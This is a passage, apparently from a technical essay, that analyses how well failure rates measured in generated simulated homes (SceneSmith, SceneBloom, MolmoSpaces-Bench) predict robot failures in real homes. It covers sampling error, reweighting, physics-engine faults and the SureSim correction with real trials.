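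ProcTHOR's designers wrote down most of the corresponding probabilities. In the systems that use language models, π is the list of prompts someone happened to use, and g(x | t) depends on the language model and the software around it. Nobody has set either to match how often things occur in homes.

Researchers usually choose prompts to show a generator's range. Pfaff and colleagues tested SceneSmith on 210 prompts, including 50 for less common room types such as pet shops and wine cellars, 25 that ask for large numbers of objects, and 10 with themes such as Star Wars. This variety helps find a generator's weaknesses, but a robot's failure rate averaged over all the scenes would give those less common rooms almost a quarter of the weight.

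This part of the distribution is easy to correct, because anyone can read and count the prompts. Suppose a robot fails in 8% of houses made from prompts that mention toddlers and in 2% of the others. If half the prompts mention toddlers, the average failure rate is 5%. If only 10% of households have toddlers according to a census, reweighting gives 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.6%. But the correction does not change the 8%, which depends on how messy the language model makes a home with a toddler.

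The homes depend on which language model the generator uses. Pfaff and colleagues reran Holodeck with GPT-5.2, keeping its prompts and tools the same, and the average number of objects per room rose from 23.0 to 27.6. In HSM, another generator, the same substitution raised the average from 22.7 to 31.2. Anyone reporting a failure rate computed with Holodeck therefore needs to name the language model, just as anyone reporting one computed with Infinigen needs to give the version number.

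The critic matters as much, since SceneSmith puts 54 objects in a room without it and about a third more with it. People who compared rooms from the two versions found the full version more realistic only 51.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, so such comparisons evidently can't determine how much clutter a room should have. The critic also lowers the scores of rooms that seem sparsely furnished or that a robot can't cross, although real homes have both kinds of room.

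Pfaff and colleagues also noticed that the agents tend to use round numbers, placing furniture exactly 1 metre from a wall or at exactly 90 degrees. SceneSmith adds random shifts to make rooms look more natural, with a default standard deviation of 3 centimetres for furniture. Suppose the designer leaves 60 centimetres between a bed and a wardrobe, and the robot needs 50 to get through. If both pieces are shifted independently, the gap has a standard deviation of 4.2 centimetres, so about 1% of such gaps are too narrow. If real gaps were spread evenly between 40 and 80 centimetres, the average would still be 60, but 25% would be too narrow.

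An experiment by Xia and colleagues gives some idea of how much the generator can affect a measured rate. They trained a robot in SAGE's scenes to drive to a table, pick up a can of cola and put it on another desk. They then tested it in SAGE's scenes and in scenes from two simplified generators they had built to imitate SceneWeaver and Holodeck.

| Policy's training scenes | Success in SAGE scenes | Success in imitation SceneWeaver scenes | Success in imitation Holodeck scenes |
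|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 46.0% | 39.1% | 24.7% |
| Imitation SceneWeaver | 14.4% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Imitation Holodeck | 13.1% | 13.5% | 16.2% |

The best policy's failure rate ranges from 54% to 75% depending on the generator, and the ranking of the two weaker policies also changes. Xia and colleagues averaged success rates over three held-out scenes with 90 starting situations each. With so few scenes, some of the differences may be due to the particular scenes rather than the generators.

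### 16 successes against 12

The robot benchmark MolmoSpaces-Bench now includes Holodeck-based scenes. Pfaff and colleagues used SceneSmith in their own robot evaluation. For each of four tasks, a language model wrote 25 prompts for scenes in which the task was possible but not already done. SceneSmith built the 100 scenes, and two policies attempted the relevant task in each.

The robot was an arm on a wheeled base. Its standard policy plans movements from 3D points that the simulator has already sorted into objects, so the test did not cover recognising objects in camera images. The second policy was a deliberately degraded version with no limits on the gripper's speed and acceleration, and with less clearance around the gripper while it carried an object.

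| Task | Standard policy | Degraded policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit from bowl to plate | 3 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Cola can from shelf to table | 6 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Cup from floor to sink | 4 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Water bottle from kitchen to living room | 3 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| All tasks | 16 of 100 | 12 of 100 |

Another language-model agent judged whether each task was complete, using object positions and images from the simulator. Pfaff and colleagues checked 300 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 299. They disagreed about a case where a fruit had landed on the edge of a plate.

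That figure makes the agent look a little better than it is, because a judge that always answered "not done" would have agreed with the humans about 90% of the time. A third of the judgments were of starting scenes, in which the task was not supposed to be complete, and the robots failed in 172 of their 200 attempts. Recognizing the 28 or so successes is a harder test, and the agent seems to have missed only one.

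Pfaff and colleagues conclude that the pipeline can detect meaningful differences between policies. The four-point gap is too small to support this. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.16 × 0.84/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) = 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +14 points. Two equally good policies would differ by four points or more about 41% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 16% and 12% at the usual 5% significance level, one would need about 1,200 trials of each policy.

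The results were not independent, however, because both policies ran in the same scenes. This can make the policies much easier to compare. If both fail in a room because the cup is out of reach, that room gives no evidence about which is better, so only scenes where one succeeds and the other fails count. If the policies were equally good, each would be equally likely to succeed in those scenes, so the comparison amounts to testing whether a coin is fair.

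Pfaff and colleagues report the totals but not the paired outcomes. The totals require the standard policy to have won four more of these scenes than the degraded one, which leaves a range of possibilities:

| Scenes won only by the standard policy | Scenes won only by the degraded policy | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the policies are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 4 | 39% |
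| 16 | 12 | 57% |

Even in the most favourable case, the difference is not significant at the 5% level, because the standard policy would have needed six wins and no losses. The paired outcomes therefore could not make this comparison significant, but they would show how many scenes a better one needs. If the degraded policy never succeeds where the standard one fails, about 200 scenes would be enough instead of 1,200. Each scene costs $14 or more, so it is worth knowing how many are needed before generating them.

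The standard policy's average failure rate of 84% also applies only to scenes that a language model wrote to be varied. Every prompt called for the objects that the task needs, whereas a real kitchen may not have the water bottle.

### SceneBloom's layouts compared with real rooms

Liu and colleagues checked their layouts against real homes more thoroughly than the other teams did. They described each room as a list of numbers, then measured how much the distribution of these lists differed between generated and real rooms.

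The list starts from a main piece of furniture. In a bedroom this is the bed, and the other furniture considered is storage and tables. In a dining room it is the table, with chairs around it, and in a living room it is also the table, with sofas and chairs. The features record:

- whether the main piece is present, and how many there are of it and of each other type;
- how far the other pieces stand from the nearest main piece, in overlapping distance bands from 0 to 4 metres;
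- how the other pieces are spread around it, for example all on one side or evenly on opposite sides;
- the angles between different types of furniture, as seen from the main piece.

Rotating the whole room does not change the features, and neither does replacing a piece of furniture with one of a different size or style in the same position.

The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a similarity score for two rooms with feature lists x and y, and Liu and colleagues use

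k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/(2σ²))

This is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 for very different ones. They set σ to the median distance between real rooms in the reference collection. The squared discrepancy between generated rooms G and real rooms R is then

MMD² = (average similarity within G) + (average similarity within R) − 2 × (average similarity between G and R)

Suppose real rooms have an average similarity of 0.6 to one another. If the generated rooms also have an average similarity of 0.6 to one another and to the real ones, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. If a generator produces the same typical bedroom every time, its rooms have a similarity of 1 to one another. Even if that bedroom has an average similarity of 0.65 to real ones, the result is 1 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.65 = 0.3. The measure therefore penalises a lack of variety as well as odd layouts. With unlimited rooms, it is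 zero only if the real and generated rooms have identical distributions of features.

This metric works like the kernel inception distance in the HSSD comparison, but it compares layout features instead of image features. Lighting and rendering therefore don't affect it, so it isolates scene-distribution error much better.

The first reference is Matterport3D, with 236 bedrooms, 62 dining rooms and 76 living rooms. The second is Scan2CAD, in which annotators matched 3D furniture models to scans of real rooms. It has no room labels, so Liu and colleagues sorted its rooms by their furniture. They found 126 distinct bedrooms, 275 dining rooms and 152 living rooms, many of them scanned more than once. Sorting this way could presumably misclassify a meeting room with a table and chairs as a dining room.

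A control shows what score to expect from real rooms. Liu and colleagues took ten real rooms, scored them against rooms from other buildings or spaces in the same collection, and repeated this 200 times. Each generator contributed ten rooms of each type. These are the averages over the three room types, with medians for the control:

| Source of rooms | MMD² from Matterport3D | MMD² from Scan2CAD |
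|---|---|---|
| Real rooms (control) | −0.001 | 0.014 |
| SceneBloom | 0.176 | 0.134 |
| SceneWeaver | 0.201 | 0.180 |
| SAGE | 0.219 | 0.225 |
| Holodeck | 0.251 | 0.234 |

The control can fall slightly below zero because the estimate leaves out each room's similarity to itself. SceneBloom is closest to real rooms in both columns. But on Matterport3D it is only 0.075 better than Holodeck and still 0.177 away from the control, so it closes about 30% of the gap between Holodeck and the control.

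These numbers also imply a minimum for the total variation distance between generated and real rooms. Similarities lie between 0 and 1, so MMD² can't exceed 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 even for distributions with nothing in common. If the distributions overlap, only the part that differs contributes, and

MMD² ≤ 2 × TV²

If the estimate of 0.176 for SceneBloom is accurate, the total variation distance is at least 0.30 for at least one of the three room types. The general bound on the difference between failure rates is therefore at least 30 percentage points for any such room type, although the actual difference may be much smaller, as with ProcTHOR's ceilings.

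Rooms that look more realistic also don't necessarily have more realistic frequencies. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, score images and object lists from each generator for realism, functionality, coherence and completeness. SAGE scored higher than SceneWeaver on all four, but SceneWeaver's layouts are closer to both collections of real rooms.

### What ten bedrooms can't show

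Some of these rankings could be due to chance. Each generator supplied only 30 rooms, and Liu and colleagues give no error bars for the scores. When they replaced the similarity function with the one used in the kernel inception distance, SceneBloom stayed first on Matterport3D, but SAGE fell behind Holodeck. A layout's absence from such a small sample is also weak evidence that the generator never produces it. A layout that makes up 10% of a generator's bedrooms has a 35% chance of not appearing among ten of them.

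Every prompt had the form "a <room type>", so the test compares the full variety of the real rooms with each system's default bedroom, dining room and living room. Requests for a student's bedroom or a living room shared by four children would produce other layouts, and the distance could go up or down. Without the examples it retrieves from a database, SceneBloom's distance from Scan2CAD rises from 0.134 to 0.217, although its distance from Matterport3D barely changes. This suggests that someone with a representative sample of homes could adjust the generator by putting those homes in the database. Liu and colleagues kept the reference rooms out of the database, so SceneBloom couldn't copy them.

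The features leave out small objects. A bedroom with a clear floor gets the same score as one littered with socks, cables and toys if the bed, tables and storage are in the same places. The features also omit doors and furniture sizes, so they can't show whether a robot fits between the bed and the wardrobe. They don't cover kitchens, bathrooms or the connections between rooms. A classifier trained to tell generated rooms from real ones could use some of this information if its inputs included it.

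### Good training houses are not necessarily typical

SceneBloom's houses are very good for training, although they differ measurably from real rooms. Liu and colleagues trained an object navigation policy from scratch in 40, 80 or 120 houses from four sources and tested it on 1,000 tasks in 36 scanned homes from HM3D. The sources were SceneBloom's houses, SceneBloom's houses with the furniture moved to random positions, other HM3D scans, and layouts that a language model had written directly as coordinates.

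| Training houses | 40 houses | 80 houses | 120 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 33.7% | 32.5% | 32.9% |
| SceneBloom, furniture at random positions | 32.5% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| Coordinates from a language model | 34.0% | 34.1% | 34.4% |
| SceneBloom | 34.7% | 35.6% | 35.6% |

An untrained version of the policy succeeded in 29.7% of tasks. Training in SceneBloom's houses raised this by 5.6 percentage points on average, and training in real scans raised it by 3.3. The differences are small for a test in 36 homes, but the policy trained in SceneBloom's houses had the highest success rate at every number of training houses.

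One likely reason is that SceneBloom's houses are easier to search than real ones. With 80 training houses, the policy chose to stop in 91.9% of its training attempts in SceneBloom's houses, compared with 75.0% in real scans, and ran out of time in the rest. Liu and colleagues argue that these more complete searches give the policy more to learn from. The same property would be a defect for estimating a failure rate, because a robot that runs out of time in a real home has failed.

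In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues took a policy that could already navigate and trained it further in single rooms from SceneBloom. They then added tall wardrobes to hide the target objects. On 864 tasks in scanned homes, the success rate was 48.3% before the extra training, 48.6% after training in the plain rooms and 49.5% after training in the rooms with wardrobes. Extra training in real scans reduced it to 47.6%. The best policy succeeded on about 11 more tasks than the original. When they removed tasks with faulty labels, the gain grew from 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points.

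Liu and colleagues also measured how often the target stays hidden when the robot turns all the way round at its starting point. It stayed hidden in 0.8% of tasks in the plain rooms, 16.4% of those in rooms with wardrobes and 58.9% of those in scanned homes. The wardrobes make the rooms more like real homes, but a large gap remains. Hiding more objects is not enough for training on its own, either. When they kept the wardrobes but moved the other furniture to random positions, even more targets were hidden, yet the policy succeeded in only 48.3% of the real tasks.

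Suppose a robot fails in 20% of tasks when it can see the target by turning round and in 60% when it can't. Because of the gap, its failure rate would be 20% in the plain rooms, 27% in the rooms with wardrobes and 44% in the scanned homes.

Reweighting could correct this, and the wardrobes are useful for evaluation as well. In the plain rooms, each task with a hidden target would need a weight of 0.589/0.008, or about 74, so a handful of tasks would determine most of the result. With the wardrobes, the weight falls to 0.589/0.164, or 3.6. The rooms with wardrobes are therefore a much better proposal distribution for importance sampling, although neither set of rooms is a sample of real homes. The weights would still treat a target behind a wardrobe as equivalent to one in another room, even though a robot may find the one behind the wardrobe far more easily.

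## MolmoSpaces-Bench: simulated success rates set against real robots

The Allen Institute for AI, which created ProcTHOR, has since combined ProcTHOR houses with scenes from an extended version of Holodeck in one large robot benchmark. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenes and MolmoSpaces-Bench, the set of robot tests run in them, and compares the simulated scores with those of real robots.

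The collection has more than 230,000 scenes: 120 handmade single rooms, 12,000 ProcTHOR houses, another 110,000 ProcTHOR houses with a much larger library of objects, 110,000 scenes designed by a language model, and a replica of the institute's kitchen.

MolmoSpaces-Bench has eight tasks. A mobile robot has to find an object or open a hinged door. A robot arm has to pick up an object, put it in or on another, put it beside another, choose between containers of different colours, or open or close drawers, cabinets, fridges and microwaves. The success criteria are lenient. An object counts as picked up once the arm has lifted it by one centimetre, and a fridge counts as open at 15% of its range, which may not be enough to take food out.

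Kim and colleagues test policies as released, with no further training in these scenes. Three of the policies, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They learned mainly from real-robot data, including DROID, a dataset recorded with a standard arm and set of cameras. A fourth policy, CAP, has a separate version for each task and uses another model to choose the point to touch.

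### The case for so many houses

Kim and colleagues want to measure performance across "the full distribution of environments a robot might encounter". They argue that physical trials alone can't do this, and that many earlier simulators had only dozens of scenes or objects.

Spreading tasks over more houses reduces sampling error. The navigation test has 2,000 tasks in 679 houses, or about three per house. If outcomes in the same house have a correlation of 0.05, the variance increases by only about 10%, whereas the same correlation multiplied it by 11 in the standard MP3D test. The opening and closing tests benefit less because their recommended scenes are the 120 hand-made rooms, so 2,000 tasks mean at least about 17 per room on average.

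But generating more scenes doesn't correct the proportions, which here come from ProcTHOR's hand-set probabilities, the language model's prompts, and several later steps that remove or reweight cases.

### From a scene to a reported rate

The language-model scenes start from written specifications that each name a type of building and one to ten rooms. In the version of the paper for a July 2026 robotics conference, Kim and colleagues show that only 19.1% of the specifications are for residential buildings, which include hostels and small hotels. The rest are for clinics, schools, offices, museums, shops and other workplaces, so an unweighted failure rate over these scenes would mostly describe non-residential buildings.

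Kim and colleagues also accentuate a style in 90% of the specifications, based on a one-line description of a person. They took the descriptions from a public collection and had a language model select people whose interests suggest large, eye-catching objects. One specification asks for the favourite waiting room of a vinyl collector who is struggling to keep the collection in check. These styles add variety but leave few ordinary homes. If style and building type are independent, about 1.9% of the specifications, or 2,100 scenes, are for residential buildings with no accentuated style.

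Reweighting could correct this imbalance but would make the results less precise. Suppose 90% of real homes have no such style, compared with 10% of the test scenes. Each scene without one would need a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each of the others 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A test with 2,000 tasks would then be about as precise as one with 250 unweighted tasks.

Once a scene exists, a program lets it settle for about 20 simulated seconds and then cleans it up:

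- It removes objects that keep jittering.
- If two loose objects overlap, it removes the smaller one. If a loose object overlaps a fixed one, it removes the loose one.
- It pulls each loose object upwards, and removes any that won't rise five centimetres and sits inside another object.
- It pushes every drawer and door. If one won't move through at least 70% of its range, it removes loose objects that are in the way.

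Removing jittering objects mostly corrects simulation mistakes, since real objects don't vibrate when left on a table. The other steps also remove situations that occur in homes, such as pans jammed into cupboards and ladles that stop drawers from opening. Overlaps are most likely where objects are densest, so removing the smaller object in each overlapping pair reduces clutter in the most crowded places. Each removal may therefore reduce simulation error while increasing scene-distribution error.

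Some scenes still contain obstructions. Only about 65% of the scenes generated with a language model passed the door and drawer test, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the layout. It is also unclear how cluttered the scenes are, because the paper gives two averages for the larger set of ProcTHOR houses, about 60 objects per scene in one table and about 105 in another.

The next step is to choose the tasks. Kim and colleagues keep a task only if the robot could physically complete it from its starting position. Like ProcTHOR's filter on target objects, this is sensible for testing a policy but leaves out requests that a household would count as failures. If s is the share of requests that the robot could physically complete and f is its failure rate on those, its failure rate on all requests is

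(1 − s) + s × f

Suppose 80% of a household's requests are feasible for the robot, and it fails at 30% of those. The benchmark would give a failure rate of 30%, but the household would experience 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%. The feasible share, s, also depends on the robot. Kim and colleagues checked feasibility with the standard DROID arm, and they acknowledge that this may favour grippers like that arm's.

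Kim and colleagues also balance the tasks across categories of objects and scenes. In one test of picking up objects, they tried each of 18 categories 55 or 56 times. π0.5 succeeded in 279 of 1,000 attempts, with results ranging from 0 out of 56 in its worst category to 48 out of 56 in its best. The overall rate of 28% weights the categories almost equally, as if people asked for a knife as often as for a mug. In a household that asked only for objects in the four best categories, π0.5 would succeed 68% of the time, compared with 4% in one that asked only for objects in the four worst.

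Finally, the failure rate depends on when an attempt ends. The 28% success rate comes from stopping the simulation as soon as the object is high enough. Kim and colleagues found that the rate falls to 18% if every attempt runs for its full length, because π0.5 sometimes puts the object down or drops it after lifting it. The failure rate is therefore 72% or 82% for the same policy in the same houses.

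### 752 attempts by real robots

Kim and colleagues compared the simulated success rates with real-world scores from RoboArena, a shared programme of robot tests, and from the paper that introduced CAP. They used Pearson's and Spearman's correlations. Pearson's is 1 if plotting the policies' real scores against their simulated ones gives a rising straight line, while Spearman's compares only the rankings.

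| Task | Pearson's correlation | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up | 0.96 (0.92 to 0.98) | 1.00 (0.93 to 1.00) |
| Opening | 0.85 (0.57 to 0.99) | 0.40 (0.20 to 1.00) |
| Closing | 0.97 (0.62 to 1.00) | 1.00 (0.20 to 1.00) |

The result for picking up uses 752 RoboArena attempts. The table follows the paper's graphs, but the text gives its Spearman correlation as 0.98. The difference is tiny. With eight policies, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to

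1 − 6 × 2/(8 × 63) = 0.976

The evidence for opening and closing is much weaker. Kim and colleagues note that they had fewer real attempts for these tasks, and the intervals are wide. For opening, the rank correlation was 0.40, so the benchmark ranked the policies only roughly correctly.

Even for picking up, the uncertainty in the correlation depends more on the number of policies than on the number of attempts. The graphs cover at most eight policies, which are four versions of CAP, the three π models and one called PaliGemma Binning. For a correlation of 0.96 across eight policies, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.99, but it assumes the policies are independent, and versions of the same policy hardly are. The published interval of 0.92 to 0.98 is narrower, presumably because it covers chance variation in the attempts and not the choice of policies.

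The two scores also measure different things, because the simulated score counts only complete successes while the real one uses RoboArena's partial credit. A robot that picks up the object in 30% of attempts and earns half credit in another 40% would score 50%, even though it fails to complete the task 70% of the time. The graph therefore doesn't show real failure rates, even for the policies it includes.

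The test locations also matter. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions that had the DROID robot compared policies in more than 600 pairwise episodes. The evaluators chose the tasks and locations themselves. This gave more varied conditions than a single laboratory would, but the locations depended on who had a DROID robot and were not a sample of homes. Figure's 30 rented homes were closer to such a sample, although they were all in the same region.

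The correlation is still good evidence for a limited conclusion. The policies ranked in almost the same order at picking up objects in simulation and on physical robots, even though the simulated attempts took place in generated houses and the real ones at universities.

### A correlation of 1 and a rate three times too low

A correlation ignores the scale of the numbers. If every real failure rate y is three times the simulated rate x, then each deviation from the average is also three times as large. Pearson's correlation is

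Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Replacing y − ȳ with 3(x − x̄) multiplies both the top and the bottom by 3, so the result is exactly 1.

This could happen if, for example, every policy failed five times as often on crowded surfaces as on clear ones, the benchmark had only clear surfaces, and half the surfaces in real homes were crowded.

| Policy | Failure rate on clear surfaces (the benchmark) | Failure rate on crowded surfaces | Failure rate in homes |
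|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| B | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| C | 8% | 40% | 24% |
| D | 12% | 60% | 36% |
| E | 18% | 90% | 54% |

The correlation between the benchmark and the homes is 1, and the benchmark ranks the policies in the correct order. But a buyer who relies on the benchmark will expect policy A to fail once in 50 attempts, and in the homes it will fail once in 17.

Tests at universities might not reveal the problem. If the evaluators also used clear tables, and the simulation were otherwise perfect, the real failure rates would be 2%, 4%, 8%, 12% and 18%. The benchmark would then match both the rates and their order in the physical trials, but still be wrong by a factor of three in homes. Researchers can use real trials to correct a simulated rate statistically, but the corrected rate applies to the kinds of places where the trials took place.

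The policies in the benchmark fail too often for their failure rates to be underestimated by a factor of three. The best of them, CAP, picks up the object in 54% of attempts, and three times its failure rate of 46% would exceed 100%. The risk of such an error grows as robots improve and fail less often. A correlation across policies with very different success rates is weak evidence that the benchmark can distinguish a policy that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 3% of the time.

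### Failures that the simulator causes

Simulator errors cause some simulated failures. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, audited five other robot benchmarks. In one recorded attempt, a policy called LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. In one four-millisecond simulation step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out of the basket and the benchmark recorded a failure.

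Zhou and colleagues traced such events to PhysX, a widely used physics engine. A fixed threshold in its collision detection made it detect an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall when the two weren't touching. The median false overlap was 21.5 millimetres. PhysX removes an overlap within one four-millisecond step, so the can had to move at 5.4 metres per second to clear that distance.

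To find out how often this decided the result, they recorded every step so that they could replay each attempt exactly. For five tasks in which LingBot-VA had to put objects into containers, they then repeated the robot's movements but limited how fast the engine could push the objects apart. Of the 40 failures with a suspicious contact, 21 became successes. Another 10 attempts went from success to failure, out of 19 successes with such a contact, because a can that flies out of a basket sometimes lands back in it.

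More than half of these 59 outcomes changed, but the overall success rate rose only from 83.1% to 87.3% because many of the changes cancelled out. A simulated rate can therefore be nearly right even when a large share of the suspicious cases are wrong. The cancellation depends on the mix of tasks, and the error would be larger with more thin-walled containers or with containers that a can rarely falls back into.

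The fault can also cause solvability checks to reject solvable tasks. RoboTwin, the benchmark with the five container tasks, skips a starting situation if its own scripted robot fails there. In the can-and-basket task, it skipped 22 situations. Zhou and colleagues found a suspicious contact in 16 of them, and the scripted robot succeeded in 13 of those 16 once they limited the separation speed.

With a corrected threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, up from 89, and HyVLA in 94, up from 90. This put LingBot-VA ahead, and the ranking of five policies in the repaired engine matched their ranking on a real robot. But HyVLA then succeeded in 196 of 200 further attempts, the same 98% rate as LingBot-VA, so the two may be equally good.

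MolmoSpaces was not part of this audit, and it probably has fewer such failures. Kim and colleagues tuned and tested their scenes mainly in MuJoCo, an engine that separates overlapping objects more gradually. On two benchmarks that use MuJoCo, Zhou and colleagues found suspicious contacts in only 2 of 400 and 5 of 300 attempts, all at much lower speeds. But MolmoSpaces scenes also run in Isaac Sim, which uses PhysX, so the failure rate in the same houses could depend on the engine.

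The settling and overlap checks in MolmoSpaces should prevent most starts in which objects are partly inside the floor or a table. In LIBERO, one of the MuJoCo benchmarks, 650 of 2,000 stored starting situations had this problem, but the objects came to rest before the robot moved, and the score barely changed.

### The right success rate with the wrong failures

A simulated success rate can also match the real one even when the robot fails for different reasons. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *WorldFailBench* using seven world models, neural networks that predict what a robot's camera will see after each movement. Developers can test a policy inside a world model without building a scene or a physics engine. Zhang and colleagues ran the same policies in world models and in a reference environment, either an ordinary simulator or a physical humanoid robot, and compared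 the failures.

They divided the failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the basket when the task was to pick up a cloth, and execution errors, such as dropping the cloth. In RoboTwin's tasks, the world models' frequencies for the two types were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. They also recorded the stage of each failure. All seven models, including the one that tracked success rates best, reproduced the differences between policies poorly on this measure.

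Zhang and colleagues then changed the scenes slightly, for example by moving a basket, and chose pairs of conditions where a policy's success rate dropped sharply from one to the other. In 95.2% of the RoboTwin comparisons, the world model underestimated the drop. Someone relying on it would think the policy coped with a wider range of scenes than it did.

MolmoSpaces uses physics engines, which may reproduce failures much better than these networks do. But a correlation between simulated and real success rates can't show that the simulator reproduces the right kinds of failure, which matters for estimating failure rates in other homes. Suppose a policy fails in 30% of attempts both in simulation and at a university. In simulation, it drops the object in 25% of attempts and hits nearby clutter in 5%. At the university, it drops the object in 5% and hits clutter in 25%. In homes with enough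 clutter to double the collisions, the simulated failure rate would be 25% + 10% = 35%, but the real one would be 5% + 50% = 55%. Reweighting the simulated results by clutter would not fix this, because the simulated failure rate is wrong for each level of clutter.

### Ranking policies and finding weaknesses

Kim and colleagues could reply that most users of a benchmark don't need an absolute failure rate, because they want to know which of two policies is better or what makes a policy fail so they can fix it. The institute (Ai2) promotes the benchmark mainly as a way to vary one factor at a time across thousands of scenes.

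This is a strong argument, and the experiments support it. When Kim and colleagues blocked the camera on the robot's wrist, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 28% to 2%. Blocking the other camera lowered it only to 20%, and changing the brightness of the lights made almost no difference. A different mix of houses is unlikely to account for a drop as large as the first one. A developer only needs to know that the policy depends heavily on one camera.

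In another experiment, Kim and colleagues changed only the verb in the instruction. π0 succeeded in 13% of attempts with wording that never occurs in the DROID recordings and in 29% with the most common wording, "put", which almost closed its gap with π0.5. A failure rate therefore also depends on how people phrase their requests, and nobody has a representative sample of those either.

The same method could help estimate an absolute failure rate. Users can make the scenes progressively more cluttered, measure the failure rate at each level, and then weight the results with survey data.

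But a ranking of policies can also depend on the mix of homes and objects, unless one policy is better on all of them. In the navigation test, the RING policy did better than DualVLN. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the style of the instructions, but RING had also trained in simulated houses similar to the benchmark's ProcTHOR houses. The ProcTHOR-trained policy that Khanna and colleagues tested had a similar advantage, which it lost in scanned homes.

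How policies compare at picking up objects can depend on the mix of object categories. CAP succeeded in 54% of attempts and π0.5 in 28%. CAP was better in 15 of the 18 categories, and π0.5 in the other three. Kim and colleagues explain that π0.5 usually grasps from above, which works well for mugs and bowls, while CAP tends to grasp from the side.

In those three categories together, π0.5 succeeded in 56% of attempts and CAP in 33%. In the other 15, π0.5 succeeded in 22% and CAP in 59%. The three categories make up a sixth of the benchmark's tasks. π0.5 would be the better choice for a household if they made up more than about 61% of its requests, which might well be the case if the robot mainly clears the table after breakfast.

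## SureSim: correcting a simulated rate with real trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method for estimating a robot's failure rate, which the correlations for MolmoSpaces-Bench don't give. SureSim combines many simulated trials with a few physical ones. Engineers repeat each physical trial in simulation and use the differences in outcome to correct the simulated rate.

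### The estimator

SureSim applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique from *Prediction-Powered Inference* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023). The technique combines a few trustworthy measurements with many machine-learning predictions. In one test, the measurements were people's labels for galaxy images, and a model predicted the same labels. Showing that more than 20% of the galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with the model's predictions and 449 without them.

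In SureSim, a physical trial replaces the human label and a simulated trial replaces the prediction. Let x̃₁, …, x̃_N be homes that engineers only simulate, and x₁, …, x_n the homes where they run both kinds of trial. The estimated failure rate is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ F_sim(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [F_real(xᵢ) − F_sim(xᵢ)]

The first term is the ordinary simulated rate. The second, called the rectifier, is the average difference between real and simulated outcomes in the paired homes. If the robot fails less often in simulation than in reality in those homes, the rectifier is positive and raises the estimate. SureSim's main version also includes the paired homes in the first average, which makes little difference when N is much larger than n.

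The simulator can be badly wrong and the estimate will still be right on average, but the method does rely on some assumptions:

- Both sets of homes come independently from the distribution that the failure rate is supposed to describe.
- Engineers build the simulated copies in the same way for both sets.
- They fix the simulator before they see the paired results. If they adjust the friction until the paired homes match, the rectifier shrinks towards zero even if the simulator is no better anywhere else.

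### Fifty homes

Suppose a robot fails in 8% of 10,000 simulated houses. Engineers then take it to 50 real homes and build a simulated copy of each. It fails in 7 of the real homes (14%) and in 5 of the copies (10%), so the corrected rate is

8% + (14% − 10%) = 12%

The precision of this estimate depends on whether the robot fails in the same homes in simulation as in the real trials. Suppose it fails in both in only two homes. Then 5 homes have only a real failure, 3 have only a simulated one, and the paired difference is +1 in 5 homes, −1 in 3 and 0 in 42. Its variance is 8/50 − 0.04² = 0.158, and the standard error is √(0.158/50), or 5.6 percentage points. The 10,000 simulations add almost nothing to that error. The 50 real trials alone have a standard error of √(0.14 × 0.86/50), or 4.9 points, so the correction has made the estimate less precise.

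If all five simulated failures happen in homes where the physical robot also fails, the simulated and real results differ in only two homes. The standard error then falls to 2.8 points, and matching that without simulation would take about 155 real homes.

In general, the correction helps when the paired differences vary less than the real outcomes do. For fairly rare failures, this means that more than about half of the homes with a simulated failure must also have a real one. Suppose a homes have a real failure, b have a simulated failure and c have both. The variance of the differences is roughly proportional to a + b − 2c, the number of homes where the real and simulated outcomes differ. The variance of the real outcomes is roughly proportional to a, so the differences vary less when c is greater than b/2.

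SureSim needs the simulator to predict in which homes a particular policy will fail. A high correlation like the one for MolmoSpaces-Bench doesn't guarantee this, because it compares the average scores of different policies.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, limit the damage from a poor simulator by giving the simulated results a weight λ:

μ̂_λ = real rate + λ × (simulated rate in the large set − simulated rate in the paired homes)

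With λ = 1 this is the original estimator, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulations. When N is large, the best λ is close to the covariance of real and simulated outcomes divided by the variance of the simulated ones. With enough data, the weighted estimate is never less precise than the real trials alone. For the 50 homes, the results are:

| Homes with both failures | Standard error with λ = 1 | Best λ | Estimate with best λ | Standard error with best λ |
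|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points | 0.29 | 13.4% | 4.8 points |
| 3 | 4.9 points | 0.51 | 13.0% | 4.4 points |
| 4 | 4.0 points | 0.73 | 12.5% | 3.8 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 0.96 | 12.1% | 2.8 points |

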